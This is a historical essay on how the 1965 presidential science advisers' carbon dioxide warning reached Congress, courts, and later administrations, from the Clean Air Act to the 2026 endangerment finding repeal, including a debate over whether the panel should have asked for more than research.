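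Oreskes and colleagues sometimes describe the science of the time as more certain than the carbon dioxide panel did. They write that leading scientists, PSAC among them, were coming to agree that global climate change was likely. Officials learned from the report that burning fuel might cause serious harm. That could still be enough to influence a law, especially one that covered dangers nobody had yet proved.

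### What reached Senator Muskie

The Act originated in the Senate Committee on Public Works. Its main author was Edmund Muskie of Maine, who chaired the committee's subcommittee on air and water pollution. The PSAC report had at least reached that subcommittee, since the record of a 1966 hearing there cites it.

The clearest evidence of what Muskie himself read concerns an article in *Science* rather than the PSAC report. Two correspondents sent him the article, which was about a report on clean air by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, in 1965. It warned that a long increase in carbon dioxide might change the global climate. On 1 October Muskie wrote to James Lodge, who had co-written the article, that he had read it. The White House released the PSAC report five weeks later, so Muskie would have known of the problem without PSAC.

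He heard much more in December 1966, when he and his aide Leon Billings attended a national conference on air pollution. Morris Neiburger, a meteorologist, said that it might become necessary to "limit or eliminate the use of fossil fuels". This was far bolder than anything in the PSAC appendix. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, promoted nuclear power by arguing that coal and oil plants could not avoid releasing carbon dioxide. Daddario said that bad news about the gas might bring "a crash program" to build nuclear plants. A Public Health Service official also mentioned PSAC's request for baseline measurements.

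Muskie's own speech did not mention carbon dioxide. He argued that clean air standards should cover subtle, long-term effects, and that the government should revise them as knowledge grew, to protect people against "unforeseen pollution hazards".

In October 1967 the Secretary of Commerce sent Muskie a report on cars and air pollution, a day before its public release. The report warned that if carbon dioxide kept rising, the warming might melt the polar ice caps. Muskie asked for the second part the same day. His files also contain a Conservation Foundation newsletter that listed carbon dioxide among the risks of "environmental Russian roulette", and the programme of a 1967 meeting at which Keeling spoke about the gas as a possible worldwide pollutant. Muskie's office kept these documents, but it is harder to tell which of them he read or remembered.

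The closest links between the warnings and the drafting of the act date from the summer of 1970. In June a presidential task force on air pollution told Nixon that air pollution's greatest consequences for human life were its effects on the climate. John Tukey, who had led the 1965 pollution panel, was a member. In July the new Council on Environmental Quality circulated a draft of its first annual report, which included a chapter on how people were accidentally changing the climate. John Whitaker, a Nixon aide, called the subject "particularly hairy". Russell Train, the council's chairman, testified about the report to Muskie's subcommittee and warned that dust and carbon dioxide could have dramatic effects on the world's temperature.

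Muskie then introduced the bill on the Senate floor, warning that uncontrolled air pollution would "threaten irreversible atmospheric and climatic changes". The *Congressional Record* for 21 September 1970 has material from the council's report seven pages later.

This evidence makes it hard to believe that Muskie had never heard of the problem. It doesn't show that he had it in mind when he worked on the bill, and one witness remembered otherwise. In an interview with McKenzie (2024), *Science historian Naomi Oreskes schools the Supreme Court on climate change*, Oreskes recalled that one of two important staff members, Billings or Tom Jorling, had told her, "we weren't even thinking about CO2". She found this hard to reconcile with the documents. But an aide could have heard Neiburger's speech in 1966 and still have been thinking about smog in 1970. Oreskes accepts that Muskie's staff were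 mainly concerned with pollution that was already making people ill.

PSAC deserves even less of the credit. Congress learned about carbon dioxide from several sources, including PSAC's report, and Muskie had first read about the problem elsewhere.

### What "climate" meant

The word "climate" in the Act could refer to more than the effects of carbon dioxide, so a senator who worried only about cooling from dust could have voted for it. In 1970 scientists disagreed about whether cooling from dust and smoke would outweigh warming from carbon dioxide. Gordon MacDonald, a geophysicist at the Council on Environmental Quality, thought that dust had had the larger effect so far. Train mentioned both dust and carbon dioxide in his testimony, but Muskie mentioned neither in his warning on the Senate floor.

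Oreskes and colleagues show that speakers at congressional hearings in 1967 generally used "climate" to mean the global climate and "microclimate" to mean a local one. This is good evidence against reading the Act as a law about local weather, but it does not help determine whether the concern was carbon dioxide or dust.

They also trace the word to a draft of June 1970 that provided for research on "climatic modification". The final Act went further and counted harm to the climate as a kind of harm to welfare, which EPA could act against. The reason someone gave the word this larger role would be the best available evidence of what Congress intended.

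Another difficulty is that it was unclear whether carbon dioxide counted as a pollutant. John Middleton, who ran the federal air pollution agency, listed it among the pollutants from cars. But the American Chemical Society wrote in 1969 that people did not commonly regard it as one. Part of the society's explanation was that nobody could control carbon dioxide without replacing combustion with another energy source. A legislator who wanted to be sure the Act covered carbon dioxide therefore had a good reason to name it, but Congress did not name it.

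The strongest evidence of what Congress intended may be in its hearings. According to Grist, Oreskes has found more than 100 hearings on carbon dioxide and the greenhouse effect from before the Act passed. She and her colleagues have promised a second paper on them, which was "still in the works" in September 2024, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Did lawmakers know role of fossil fuels in climate change*. Their published study is mainly about the science and how it spread.

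Some accounts of the study claim more than that. Inside Climate News' *Memo to the Supreme Court* describes it as trying to establish that the lawmakers "were intent on limiting" carbon dioxide emissions. Oreskes made a more careful claim to McKenzie, that Congress wrote a broad law because it expected to learn more about long-term pollutants and wanted EPA to be able to regulate them once it did. Her claim fits Muskie's 1966 speech well, and it could be true even if nobody in 1970 planned to limit carbon dioxide.

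### Two Supreme Court decisions

The Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion about the law in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), but it took the opposite view of the history. EPA had refused to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, and Massachusetts and others sued. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, found the Act's definition of an air pollutant "capacious" enough to include carbon dioxide. He reasoned that Congress had written a flexible law so that EPA could respond to changing circumstances. He did not think Congress had known much about this danger, because in 1970 "the study of climate change was in its infancy".

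Oreskes and colleagues call that remark misleading. They agree that climate modelling was in its infancy but point out that scientists had been working on carbon dioxide and climate for more than a century. They suggest that Stevens may have borrowed the word from the Council on Environmental Quality's first report, which used "infancies" for the science of changing the weather on purpose.

Stevens's mistake about the history did not weaken his legal argument. If Congress wrote a law to cover dangers it could not yet foresee, EPA can regulate carbon dioxide whether or not anyone in 1970 was thinking about it. Some of the law's breadth also dates from 1977, when Congress expanded the definition of an air pollutant and allowed EPA to act on dangers it could reasonably anticipate. This test was closer to the "reasonable doubt" standard the pesticide panel had wanted in 1963.

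What Congress knew became more important with *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). In 2015 EPA had issued a plan to cut emissions from power plants, partly by shifting production from coal to cleaner sources. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that an agency needs "clear congressional authorization" for a step of such economic and political significance, and that the Act did not provide it. Justice Elena Kagan dissented, but she too assumed that Congress had not foreseen the problem, and counted climate change among the things that Congress "knew it couldn't then know".

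This decision restricted how EPA could regulate power plants but left in place the Court's 2007 ruling that carbon dioxide is an air pollutant. McKenzie's claim that it "all but reversed" the earlier ruling is therefore too strong.

Oreskes and colleagues respond to Roberts with evidence that people in the 1960s understood the economic stakes. Seaborg and the American Chemical Society saw that controlling carbon dioxide could mean changing how the country produced its power. The historians concede that the Act does not specifically authorize the kind of trading system that EPA might have used.

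This evidence could also help the other side. If the drafters knew that limiting carbon dioxide would transform the electricity and car industries, it is odd that they left the gas out of the text. A judge could conclude that they avoided the decision or left it to a later Congress. Congress's silence is easier to explain if it knew little about carbon dioxide.

Lawyers who admire the research doubt that it will persuade the Court. Michael Burger of Columbia Law School told Inside Climate News that the current majority uses history selectively. Ann Carlson of UCLA told Grist that the conservative justices could find other reasons to strike down regulations. Michael Oppenheimer, a climate scientist at Princeton, thought the study could be "of critical importance" if anyone asked the Court to reconsider *Massachusetts v. EPA*.

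### The endangerment finding and its repeal

After the 2007 decision, EPA still had to decide whether greenhouse gases were dangerous before it could limit emissions. In December 2009 it published the endangerment finding, a formal determination that six of these gases threaten public health and welfare. EPA then set binding limits on greenhouse gas emissions from new vehicles. It expanded these standards through a series of rules between 2010 and 2024, according to Foley & Lardner's *Trump Administration Repeals Endangerment Finding*.

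EPA announced in March 2025 that it would repeal its 2009 endangerment finding, issued a proposal in August, and announced the final rule on 12 February 2026, according to National Law Review's *In a Significant Step Towards Deregulation, EPA Repeals 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026). The rule, which took effect on 20 April, also removed all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles from model year 2012 onwards. On 17 September EPA published a separate repeal of most of its 2024 carbon standards for power plants, as Johansson (2026) reports in *GHG Standards Repeal*.

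EPA justified the February repeal mainly by reinterpreting the law. According to Nashashibi's *EPA Rescinds Motor Vehicle GHG Endangerment Finding, Repeals Federal Emissions Standards*, the agency decided that the Act does not authorise it to regulate vehicles' greenhouse gases in response to global climate change. It cited the principle Roberts applied in 2022 and made no new scientific determination about the danger. The evidence from the 1960s bears directly on this argument because Muskie and his colleagues heard experts describe carbon dioxide as a form of air pollution with global effects.

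Health and environmental groups challenged the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington on 18 February, and a coalition of states that included Massachusetts and California followed on 19 March. The case has moved slowly. Menton (2026), a supporter of the repeal, writes in the blog post *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* that in April the court set deadlines for preliminary motions but not for the main arguments. Jones (2026) notes in *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* that both this case and the one over power plants were still pending on 19 November.

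The historians have tried to bring the record to people who could use it. In February 2022, while the West Virginia case was pending, they published *The Supreme Court case that could limit the EPA's power* (Oreskes, Lanier-Christensen and colleagues, 2022), a newspaper article disputing the industry's argument that "no one knew" about carbon dioxide in 1970. In June 2023, Oreskes described the Ginsberg letter in testimony to a Senate committee (Oreskes, 2023).

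The early dispute in the current litigation has been about matters other than what Congress knew in 1970. Most of the challengers asked the court in July 2026 to pause the case because EPA had changed its analysis of whether vehicle standards would be "futile". The passage that Menton quotes in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026) concerns data and methods that EPA had not disclosed.

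### Thirty-nine years

EPA made its finding 39 years after the Act, and only after losing a lawsuit. Over that time, carbon dioxide in the air rose from about 326 to about 388 parts per million. The pre-industrial level was about 278, so the amount people had added more than doubled.

The delay began because EPA concentrated in the 1970s on pollutants that were doing people immediate harm, which Oreskes thinks was reasonable. She also told McKenzie that scientists and regulators had often written of dealing with carbon dioxide "in due course", by which they probably meant within the decade.

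The ban on DDT also came late, but that delay did less lasting damage because residues fell and ospreys began to recover. Much of the carbon dioxide people emitted between 1970 and 2009 will stay in the air for centuries, and a later limit cannot remove it.

One can still argue that the warning proved useful decades later, if the PSAC report helped put the word "climate" into the Act. Congress passed no cap on carbon dioxide in those decades, so when EPA eventually wanted to regulate the gas, it had to rely on the 1970 Act. But the justices who confirmed EPA's power to do so in 2007 believed that Congress had hardly known about the problem, and they were unaware of any influence the report had had on the law.

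The broad wording also made the power easier for EPA to give up. The agency did so in 2026 by reinterpreting the Act, without any new finding that carbon dioxide was harmless. A clause naming carbon dioxide would have been much harder to reinterpret, but the 1965 panel had not asked Congress for one.

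## The view that the carbon dioxide report asked for too little, and the defence of waiting

The carbon dioxide panel asked for measurements, research and a study of ways to cool the planet, but proposed no limit, tax or target. Critics think this explains much of what followed, because a president who accepted the whole appendix would only have had to decide how much research to fund. Defenders reply that research was the right request, since nobody yet knew how large the danger was.

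### What the critics argue

The report's reception fits the critics' view. Hart and Victor, whom Hudson quotes, judged that it "seems to have made little substantive impression on policymakers". Newspapers took more interest, but the proposal that made headlines was not about climate. The Fargo *Forum* led its front-page story with the tax on pollution and junked cars that the Environmental Pollution Panel had recommended in the main report. A New Jersey paper ran an article headed "Air Pollution is Menacing Earth's Climate", but its reporter had no climate proposal to describe.

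The pollution panel was therefore willing to suggest measures that would cost people money. It did not connect the tax with carbon dioxide, although the appendix called the gas "the invisible pollutant".

Spencer Weart, a historian of physics, describes a long series of such reports in the American Institute of Physics' *Government* (2026). From the 1960s to the late 1980s, expert panels recommended no big changes in policy and kept concluding, in Weart's mocking capitals, that More Money Should Be Spent on Research. Weart attributes inaction less to this habit than to the lack of any agency, profession or lobby responsible for the climate. In the mid-1960s the government spent roughly $50 million a year on meteorological research, and climate change got a few percent of that, or perhaps $2 million. Politicians also had little reason to care about the distant future. One scientist recalled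 that when he told an official about problems that might develop in fifty years, the official told him to come back in forty-nine.

The historian Joshua Howe puts more of the blame on the scientists' approach. Lydgate (2014) explains in "Behind the Curve", an article on Howe's book of the same name, that climate scientists were uneasy as advocates. They asked for more research and trusted that better information would lead to better decisions, a belief Howe calls the "forcing function of knowledge" and considers mistaken. He also thinks that by resting their whole case on science, scientists and environmentalists made it an easy target for anyone who wanted to stop a policy. Howe is criticising fifty years of climate politics, and the 1965 panel is only an early example.

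Howe's history also shows why scientists rarely asked for more. In 1976 the climatologist Stephen Schneider published a popular book calling for action. His colleagues resented it, and he nearly lost his job at the National Center for Atmospheric Research.

A less charitable explanation is that researchers ask for research because their livelihoods depend on it. Keeling sat on the panel that recommended continuing his own measurements, whose funding had been under threat two years earlier. The recommendation was still a good one, because those measurements had produced the appendix's firmest finding and a gap in the record could not be filled later.

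### When waiting pays

The panel could not yet predict the effects on climate, but hoped to do so within two or three years. An economist would defend its advice by citing the value of information. If a wrong decision would do serious harm and the facts will soon be known, it can be better to wait for them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that limiting fuel use costs $30 billion. There is an even chance that warming will be serious, in which case it does $100 billion of damage if nobody limits fuel use. If warming is not serious, it does no harm. A government can act now, never act, or spend ten years on research and act only if it shows that warming will be serious. If warming is serious, waiting allows $10 billion of damage that later action cannot prevent. The table leaves out the cost of the research, which is small by comparison.

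| Choice | Cost if warming is serious | Cost if it is harmless | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | $30 billion | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| Never act | $100 billion | Nothing | $50 billion |
| Study, then act on bad news | $40 billion | Nothing | $20 billion |

Waiting is the best choice here, and saves $10 billion on average compared with acting now. This result depends on three assumptions:

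- **The delay does little damage.** If ten years of delay caused more than $30 billion of unavoidable damage, acting now would be cheaper.
- **The research gives an answer.** If the government knows no more after ten years than it did at the start, it should act anyway, and it will have paid $35 billion on average instead of $30 billion.
- **The government acts on bad news.** If there is only an even chance that it will, waiting costs $35 billion on average. Waiting beats acting now only if the chance is better than two in three.

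In 1965 the first two assumptions looked reasonable. Carbon dioxide was rising slowly, and the panel expected useful predictions soon. It also thought reflecting particles might cool the earth at a reasonable cost. Anyone who expected a cheap remedy later had little reason to pay for an expensive one now. The panel did not make this argument, but Weart reports that leading experts of the period thought technical schemes could counteract warming if it ever became annoying.

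The panel had no special skill in political forecasting, and to assume that a government will act on bad news is to make a political forecast. Howe attacks the same assumption, since the "forcing function of knowledge" amounts to a belief that the government will almost certainly act.

### The first answers, and what Nixon's advisers did with them

The panel was right about how soon better predictions would come. In 1967 Manabe and Richard Wetherald published a calculation that allowed for the heat carried upwards by rising air, which Möller had left out. With relative humidity held constant, doubling the carbon dioxide warmed the surface by a little over 2°C. The panel's figures had implied a range of 1.8°C to 12°C, so two years of work had eliminated most of it. However, the calculation treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and could not predict changes in particular regions.

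The White House seems to have missed this improvement. On 17 September 1969 Daniel Patrick Moynihan, an adviser to President Nixon, sent a memo on carbon dioxide to John Ehrlichman, another senior aide, and attached the 1965 panel's conclusions. Moynihan (1969) wrote that the gas would rise 25 percent by 2000, which could warm the earth by 7°F and raise the sea by 10 feet. "Goodbye New York," he added. "Goodbye Washington, for that matter." The 7°F was the top of the panel's range, and the panel had not forecast a 10-foot rise in the sea.

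Moynihan suggested beginning with a worldwide monitoring system, perhaps through NATO. He mentioned ending fossil fuel burning only in brackets, as an example of the "fairly mammoth" efforts people could conceive of. This is some of the best evidence for the critics, because even an aide who took the danger more seriously than the panel did proposed roughly the same measures. But he had thought of the stronger measure without the panel's help and evidently considered it unrealistic, so a bolder appendix probably would not have changed his advice.

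The Nixon White House did not fully carry out even the monitoring. In December 1971 its science office drew up a six-year plan for six global and ten regional stations, which would cost up to $23 million a year. Inside Climate News' *Nixon Advisers' Climate Research Plan* reports that the government never adopted the plan, and that archivists have found no record of why. The planners had written in the cost-benefit section that the benefits were "immense, but not quantifiable", since the work would help ensure "man's survival". In 1973 the government did open a few more stations, including one in Alaska and one in American Samoa. Nixon abolished his science office the same year.

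The government's unwillingness to spend $23 million a year on monitoring weakens the defence of waiting, which assumes that the government is funding the research needed to answer the question. In 1974 federal spending on climate research was still below $20 million, according to Weart, and a committee of the National Academy of Sciences wanted it doubled, then doubled again by 1980. This unwillingness also casts doubt on the critics' view that the report asked for too little, because a government that would not fund monitoring was unlikely to restrict coal at a panel's request.

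### Carter, coal and synthetic fuel

In 1977 Revelle chaired another study, this time for the National Research Council, which carries out the Academy's work for the government. The National Research Council's *Energy and Climate* (1977) used a newer model by Manabe and Wetherald that covered the atmosphere in three dimensions. For a doubling of carbon dioxide, it gave 2°C to 3°C of warming at middle latitudes, three or four times as much near the poles, and 7 percent more rain and snow. By 2150 to 2200 the world might be more than 6°C warmer. (Weart puts this warming in the middle of the 21st century, at least a hundred years too early.)

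Revelle's new panel was much clearer than the 1965 one about timing. It said that replacing fossil fuels would take decades, and so would the research needed to decide whether to do it. The effects of a century of fossil fuel use would take a thousand years to fade. If governments postponed the decision until people felt the effects, the panel wrote, "the die will already have been cast". Even so, it mainly recommended a worldwide research programme and new institutions to run it. It also called for the "prompt implementation" of energy conservation, in one sentence of a paragraph about further studies.

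On 7 July 1977, President Carter's science adviser, the geophysicist Frank Press, made a similar argument in a memo to him, *Release of Fossil CO2 and the Possibility of a Catastrophic Climate Change* (Press, 1977). Press estimated that carbon dioxide might reach 1.5 to 2 times its pre-industrial level within 60 years and warm the world by 0.5°C to 5°C. He called the problem urgent because the country could not switch quickly to other fuels once the effects became evident, and the situation "could grow out of control". He did not think the evidence justified emergency limits on fossil fuels, but he told Carter that long-term energy strategy must now take carbon dioxide into account, with more use of nuclear power and more research on solar and other renewable energy. Deceleration describes a stamp on the memo showing that the president saw it.

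Press had given Carter a decision to make, but Carter's energy policy largely favoured fuels that release more carbon dioxide. The country was short of oil, and the administration wanted to use the country's coal. In July 1979 Carter proposed an $88 billion programme to make liquid fuel from coal and oil shale. These synthetic fuels release more carbon dioxide than ordinary oil, partly because making them uses so much energy. According to *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* (Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel, 2010), an official at the Environmental Protection Agency wrote in a 1980 article that the administration's policy was to burn three times more coal by 1995. Her article covered acid rain and water quality but did not mention carbon dioxide.

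Some scientists objected to the synthetic fuels. Ruth Clusen, an assistant secretary at the Department of Energy, had suggested that making one to two million barrels a day would add only about 1 percent to the world's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The ecologist George Woodwell replied that there was little basis for allowing the problem to get worse. One percent is a small share, but almost any single source of carbon dioxide looks small beside the world total, so Clusen's argument would excuse nearly all of them.

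Gordon MacDonald, who sat on PSAC when it issued the 1965 report, attacked the subsidies in the *Washington Post*. He was also the lead author of a 1979 study by JASON, a group of scientists who usually advised on defence. The study found that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the world by 2°C to 3°C, but concluded that "now is not the proper moment to undertake far-reaching actions". MacDonald's two positions are consistent, because refusing to subsidise a new source of carbon dioxide is a much smaller step than restricting the existing ones, and makes sense even for a government still waiting for better evidence. The defence of waiting can therefore justify the lack of limits in 1979 but not the $88 billion.

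### The Charney report

Senator Ribicoff, who had held the pesticide hearings in 1963, noticed MacDonald's article. The West German chancellor had also recently warned him about carbon dioxide, and Ribicoff asked the Academy for guidance. The White House science office also asked the Academy, and in July 1979 the meteorologist Jule Charney gathered a small group at Woods Hole for five days.

Charney's group concluded that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the world by 1.5°C to 4.5°C. Its members looked for an overlooked process that might make the warming negligible and found none. They also warned that the ocean might delay the warming by several decades as it absorbed heat. Waiting for visible proof is therefore risky, because by the time people can measure serious warming, the carbon dioxide already in the air will cause more.

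The best-known sentence in the National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979) draws that conclusion: "A wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late." Weart attributes it to Charney's group, but it comes from a foreword by Verner Suomi, who chaired the board that oversaw the study. The group itself did not recommend any policy and said it could not yet project the effects on society.

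By the test of the invented example, the answer had now arrived, because the estimate was about as good as anyone would produce for a generation. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews the science, gave the same range for climate sensitivity, 1.5°C to 4.5°C, in 1990 and 2013, and narrowed it substantially only in 2021. Scientists learned a great deal in those years about other matters, such as regional effects and whether warming had begun, but a government that wanted a better figure for climate sensitivity before acting would have had to wait four decades.

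The Carter administration did not change course. Revolution in Iran had cut off that country's oil exports, drivers were queuing for petrol again, and officials worried that alarming statements about the climate would cause panic. In April 1980 Press reacted angrily to a draft report on carbon dioxide by the Council on Environmental Quality. He said that raising widespread concern about hazards that were still so speculative was "a serious disservice to the public". Three years earlier, with weaker evidence, he had told Carter that the problem was urgent, but the politics of energy had since become much harder.

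Later in 1980, Congress passed the Energy Security Act, which both set up the synthetic fuels programme and ordered the Academy to study carbon dioxide. The government was therefore committing money to synthetic fuels before it had the study's results. Congress abandoned the programme in the mid-1980s, after oil prices had fallen.

### "Concern, but not panic"

President Reagan's administration thought research on carbon dioxide was unnecessary and planned to cut it. After the *New York Times* reported the NASA scientist James Hansen's finding that the world had been warming, the Department of Energy withdrew money it had promised him, and he had to lay off five people. Members of Congress, including Al Gore, a former student of Revelle's, held hearings that prevented the worst of the cuts.

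The study that Congress had ordered came out in 1983 as *Changing Climate*. Its committee, chaired by the physicist William Nierenberg, found "reason for concern, but not panic". It expected warming in the lower half of Charney's range, remarked that people already live in every climate and move easily between them, and recommended more monitoring and research. Weart faults the committee for overlooking the delay caused by the ocean. Smagorinsky, who had also served on the 1965 panel, did repeat Charney's findings on that delay in his chapter, *Effects of Carbon Dioxide*, but the summary again left out this reason for urgency.

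Historians disagree about how the committee reached its conclusions. Oreskes and two co-authors argued in 2008 that scientists were moving towards a consensus for action by 1980, and that Nierenberg, the chairman, altered the summary to play down the physical scientists' concerns. Nierenberg's son and daughter, writing with colleagues, reply that the whole committee agreed to the summary, and that earlier reports had not called for action either. They have a family interest, but they are right about the JASON and Charney reports. If there was no agreement on limiting emissions even in 1980, it is hard to fault five scientists for not proposing limits in 1965. But, as Howe complains, fifteen years of better evidence had not made the Academy's committees any more willing to propose them.

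The Environmental Protection Agency published its own study three days before *Changing Climate*. It was more anxious in tone, but it concluded that only a ban on coal would delay the warming much, and that a ban was out of the question. The Reagan administration attacked the study anyway.

### What the delay cost

According to the modern carbon budget, people released about 11 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 1965, nearly 20 billion in 1979 and about 38 billion in 2024. The concentration of carbon dioxide in the air shows more clearly when the harm from waiting began to grow. The table uses 278 parts per million for the pre-industrial level, 320 for 1965, 337 for 1979 and about 428 for 2026. The 1979 figure comes from All Our Yesterdays' *July 7, 1979* (2026).

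| Period | Rise in carbon dioxide (parts per million) | Share of the rise to date |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1965 | 42 | 28% |
| 1965 to 1979 | 17 | 11% |
| 1979 to 2026 | 91 | 61% |

Waiting from 1965 until the Charney report therefore accounts for only about a ninth of the rise so far. This share somewhat understates the effect of waiting, because annual emissions grew by about three-quarters in those years, and the power stations and vehicles built then would keep burning fuel long afterwards. Even so, the defence of waiting is strong for 1965. It is much weaker for 1979, when the main question had been answered and most of the increase was still to come.

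The United States could not have prevented all of this increase, because the figures show what the whole world added during the wait, and the country controlled only its own emissions. The 1965 report had warned that national efforts could not control the changes in climate.

### Whether a clear request would have been enough

The pesticide report is a good test of the critics' view. Its panel stated a clear goal, and the government still took nine years to ban most uses of DDT. Acting on pesticides was also much easier than acting on carbon dioxide, because the harm was already visible, officials could cancel registrations and farmers had other chemicals. The government would probably have taken a good deal longer to act on a 1965 request to burn less coal.

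One case is not enough to settle the question, but later requests about carbon dioxide were no more successful. Press asked Carter to include the gas in his energy strategy, but the administration went on to promote coal. Around 1979 MacDonald openly advocated a tax on carbon emissions, which was unusual for a scientist at the time, but the government did not adopt one.

Governments have sometimes responded quickly to a threat to the atmosphere. In the mid-1970s scientists found that chemicals used in spray cans could damage the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Congress restricted the chemicals in 1977, and ten years later the United States and many other countries signed a treaty to limit their production. Weart points out that the danger was well publicised and immediate, and that companies found they could switch profitably to other chemicals. Cheap substitutes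 also helped to end the use of DDT. Coal and oil had no cheap substitute in 1965, and the panel could not have created one by asking for limits.

The claim that a clear request would have been enough is therefore very hard to defend. The weaker claim that such a request would have helped is plausible. The pesticide panel's goal gave officials a standard to cite in 1964, when three departments agreed to review each other's decisions, but the carbon dioxide panel gave them nothing similar. It could have asked for something between research and limits, such as a review of energy policy once the new models were ready, with a statement of how much warming would justify action. This would have required almost nothing of officials in 1965, and the first review would have been due in about 1968.

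## The view that the advisers had no power to follow up

Some people explain the weak response to both reports by the advisers' lack of power to follow up. The panels dissolved once they had reported, so the carbon dioxide panel, which reported in 1965, no longer existed to carry out any review of energy policy in 1968. PSAC could not give orders, so it depended on the president's attention, and the president's orders went to departments that the advisers had often just criticised.

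### Committees that come and go

In *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors*, Primack and von Hippel describe how officials filter information. They add that after some years a department has settled procedures, powerful allies and its own version of the facts, which they call "bureaucratic truth". Outside advisers can tell the president what his officials left out, but a temporary panel does this only once, and Primack and von Hippel note that the problems remain after the committees have gone.

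Their example is the supersonic airliner that the government was helping to develop. In 1960 a NASA report stressed that the airliner's designers should minimise engine noise at take-off and landing. By the time officials had to choose the engines, they had forgotten the advice.

The pesticide panel foresaw this difficulty. The President's Science Advisory Committee called the existing arrangements for coordinating pesticide policy inadequate. It asked for "clear assignments of responsibility" and for reviews that would continue after the panel's work ended, but did not ask to do the reviewing itself. That job went to the three departments that the report had criticised. They did it under their 1964 agreement, which they replaced with a stronger one in January 1970, according to the Department of the Interior's *Federal Departments Announce New Pesticide Coordination Actions* (1970).

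A panel of federal officials began the pesticide inquiry, and PSAC took over later, apparently because Kennedy was concerned. Without his interest, the departments would probably have reviewed their own work.

Kennedy's interest mattered less after the report came out. He died six months later, but in the spring of 1964 the departments still signed their agreement and Congress ended protest registration. Officials had reasons to continue under a president who cared less about the subject, because Kennedy had announced his instructions in public and Ribicoff's Senate inquiry was still under way. Advisers may need a president's attention to get a decision, but they don't always need it throughout the work that follows.

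### The Norfolk spraying

Agriculture Department officials told the pesticide panel, in what one member called a "long hot session", that they planned to spray Norfolk, Virginia, with dieldrin to control the white-fringed beetle.

The department sprayed even though the panel had good reasons to object. Dieldrin was many times more toxic to mammals and birds than DDT, and one to three pounds an acre killed many of the wild mammals in a treated area. Norfolk was a city, so people would be living among the residues. The department had also been trying to eradicate this beetle for years without success.

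Norfolk is the clearest case of advice failing because the advisers lacked power. The panel knew about the plan in time and raised its objection with the officials in charge, who were free to ignore it. The Department of Agriculture also had a seat on the board that reviewed such programmes.

Wiesner could have taken the objection to Kennedy, who was following the inquiry closely. Primack and von Hippel do not say whether Wiesner tried. If he did not, the panel had more influence than it used, and may have been saving it for the final report.

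In that report the panel wrote that federal programmes should be "models of correct practice" and that every large operation should end with a complete published account. Primack and von Hippel think the Norfolk spraying may have prompted the panel's criticism of eradication, but the dieldrin had already been applied by the time the panel reported.

### One department, two jobs

The Agriculture Department, which sprayed Norfolk, also decided which pesticides companies could sell. By the mid-1960s Americans could buy hundreds of synthetic pesticides in tens of thousands of preparations, and spent more than a billion dollars a year on them. Primack and von Hippel give the department much of the credit for creating this market. County agents, who taught farmers the results of agricultural research, joined the chemical companies' salesmen in urging farmers to rely almost entirely on chemicals.

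In September 1968, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress, published *Need to improve regulatory enforcement procedures involving pesticides*, an audit of how the department policed the market. According to a later GAO audit, *Pesticides* (1974), the main finding was that the department referred no manufacturers to the Department of Justice for prosecution in fiscal years 1959 to 1968, although some firms had committed serious and repeated violations.

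Half of that period came after the PSAC report. The panel had criticized how the department approved pesticides but had said little about prosecuting companies that broke the rules, so its advice mostly did not cover this failure. The failure is still relevant because the same department had to carry out that advice.

Other investigators soon found more to criticise. GAO's *Need to resolve questions of safety involving certain registered uses of lindane* dealt with pellets of lindane, a persistent insecticide, and a manufacturer was still fighting restrictions on such pellets in court in 1972. In November 1969 the House Committee on Government Operations published *Deficiencies in administration of Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act*, a report on the law that the first auditors had found the department was not enforcing.

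One defence of the department is that Congress had given it a weak law. Large (1973), in *The Federal Environmental Pesticide Control Act of 1972*, explains that the 1947 pesticide law was meant mainly to ensure that farmers got a product that worked and had adequate instructions on the label. The law provided only criminal penalties and did not let the department order a company to recall a product. Even a department with no interest in selling pesticides would have struggled with it. But the department could have asked for prosecutions, and the law's weakness is a poor explanation for why there were none for ten years.

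The department's handling of DDT shows how it could avoid a decision. Five environmental groups petitioned the Secretary of Agriculture to cancel every DDT registration and to suspend sales in the meantime. He cancelled four uses, invited comments on the others and did nothing about suspension. When the groups sued, he argued that only companies could challenge his decisions, and that he had not yet made a final decision for a court to review. In 1970 a federal appeals court rejected both arguments and held that his inaction had the same effect on the groups as a refusal.

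PSAC had no such remedy. If a department neither accepted nor rejected a recommendation, the committee could only complain to the president again.

### When the science adviser made a promise

A White House office did not give the science adviser command of the departments either. In October 1969 DuBridge, who held the post under Nixon, announced that Agriculture would cancel the registration of the weedkiller 2,4,5-T for food crops. Tests following the PSAC report had linked the chemical to birth defects. The departments resented the announcement because they considered such decisions their own. A senior Agriculture official later had to explain to a congressman why the department had not made the cancellations promised in earlier statements.

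DuBridge had promised restrictions that only a department could impose, and they came later and on the departments' terms. On 15 April 1970 three secretaries announced the immediate suspension of liquid 2,4,5-T for use around homes and on lakes, ponds and ditch banks. According to the Department of the Interior's *Home Use of 2,4,5-T Suspended* (1970), they acted under the new agreement they had signed in January. The delay was short compared with the one over DDT, so DuBridge's announcement may well have helped.

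### Carbon dioxide after November 1965

When Johnson released the 1965 report, he asked the agencies to consider its recommendations and report back to him. The closest thing to a reply about carbon dioxide is a 1966 report to Hornig, in which the interdepartmental committee on atmospheric science made the subject a research priority. It is unclear whether any department answered Johnson himself on the subject.

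Hornig was in a weaker position than Wiesner had been, because Kennedy had chosen him as science adviser shortly before dying and Johnson inherited him. He could still get the president's attention in January 1965, when Johnson wrote to the members of the pollution panel the day after receiving a memo from Hornig. But Hornig gave his July progress report to Califano, the president's domestic adviser, though that may have been only a sensible division of labour.

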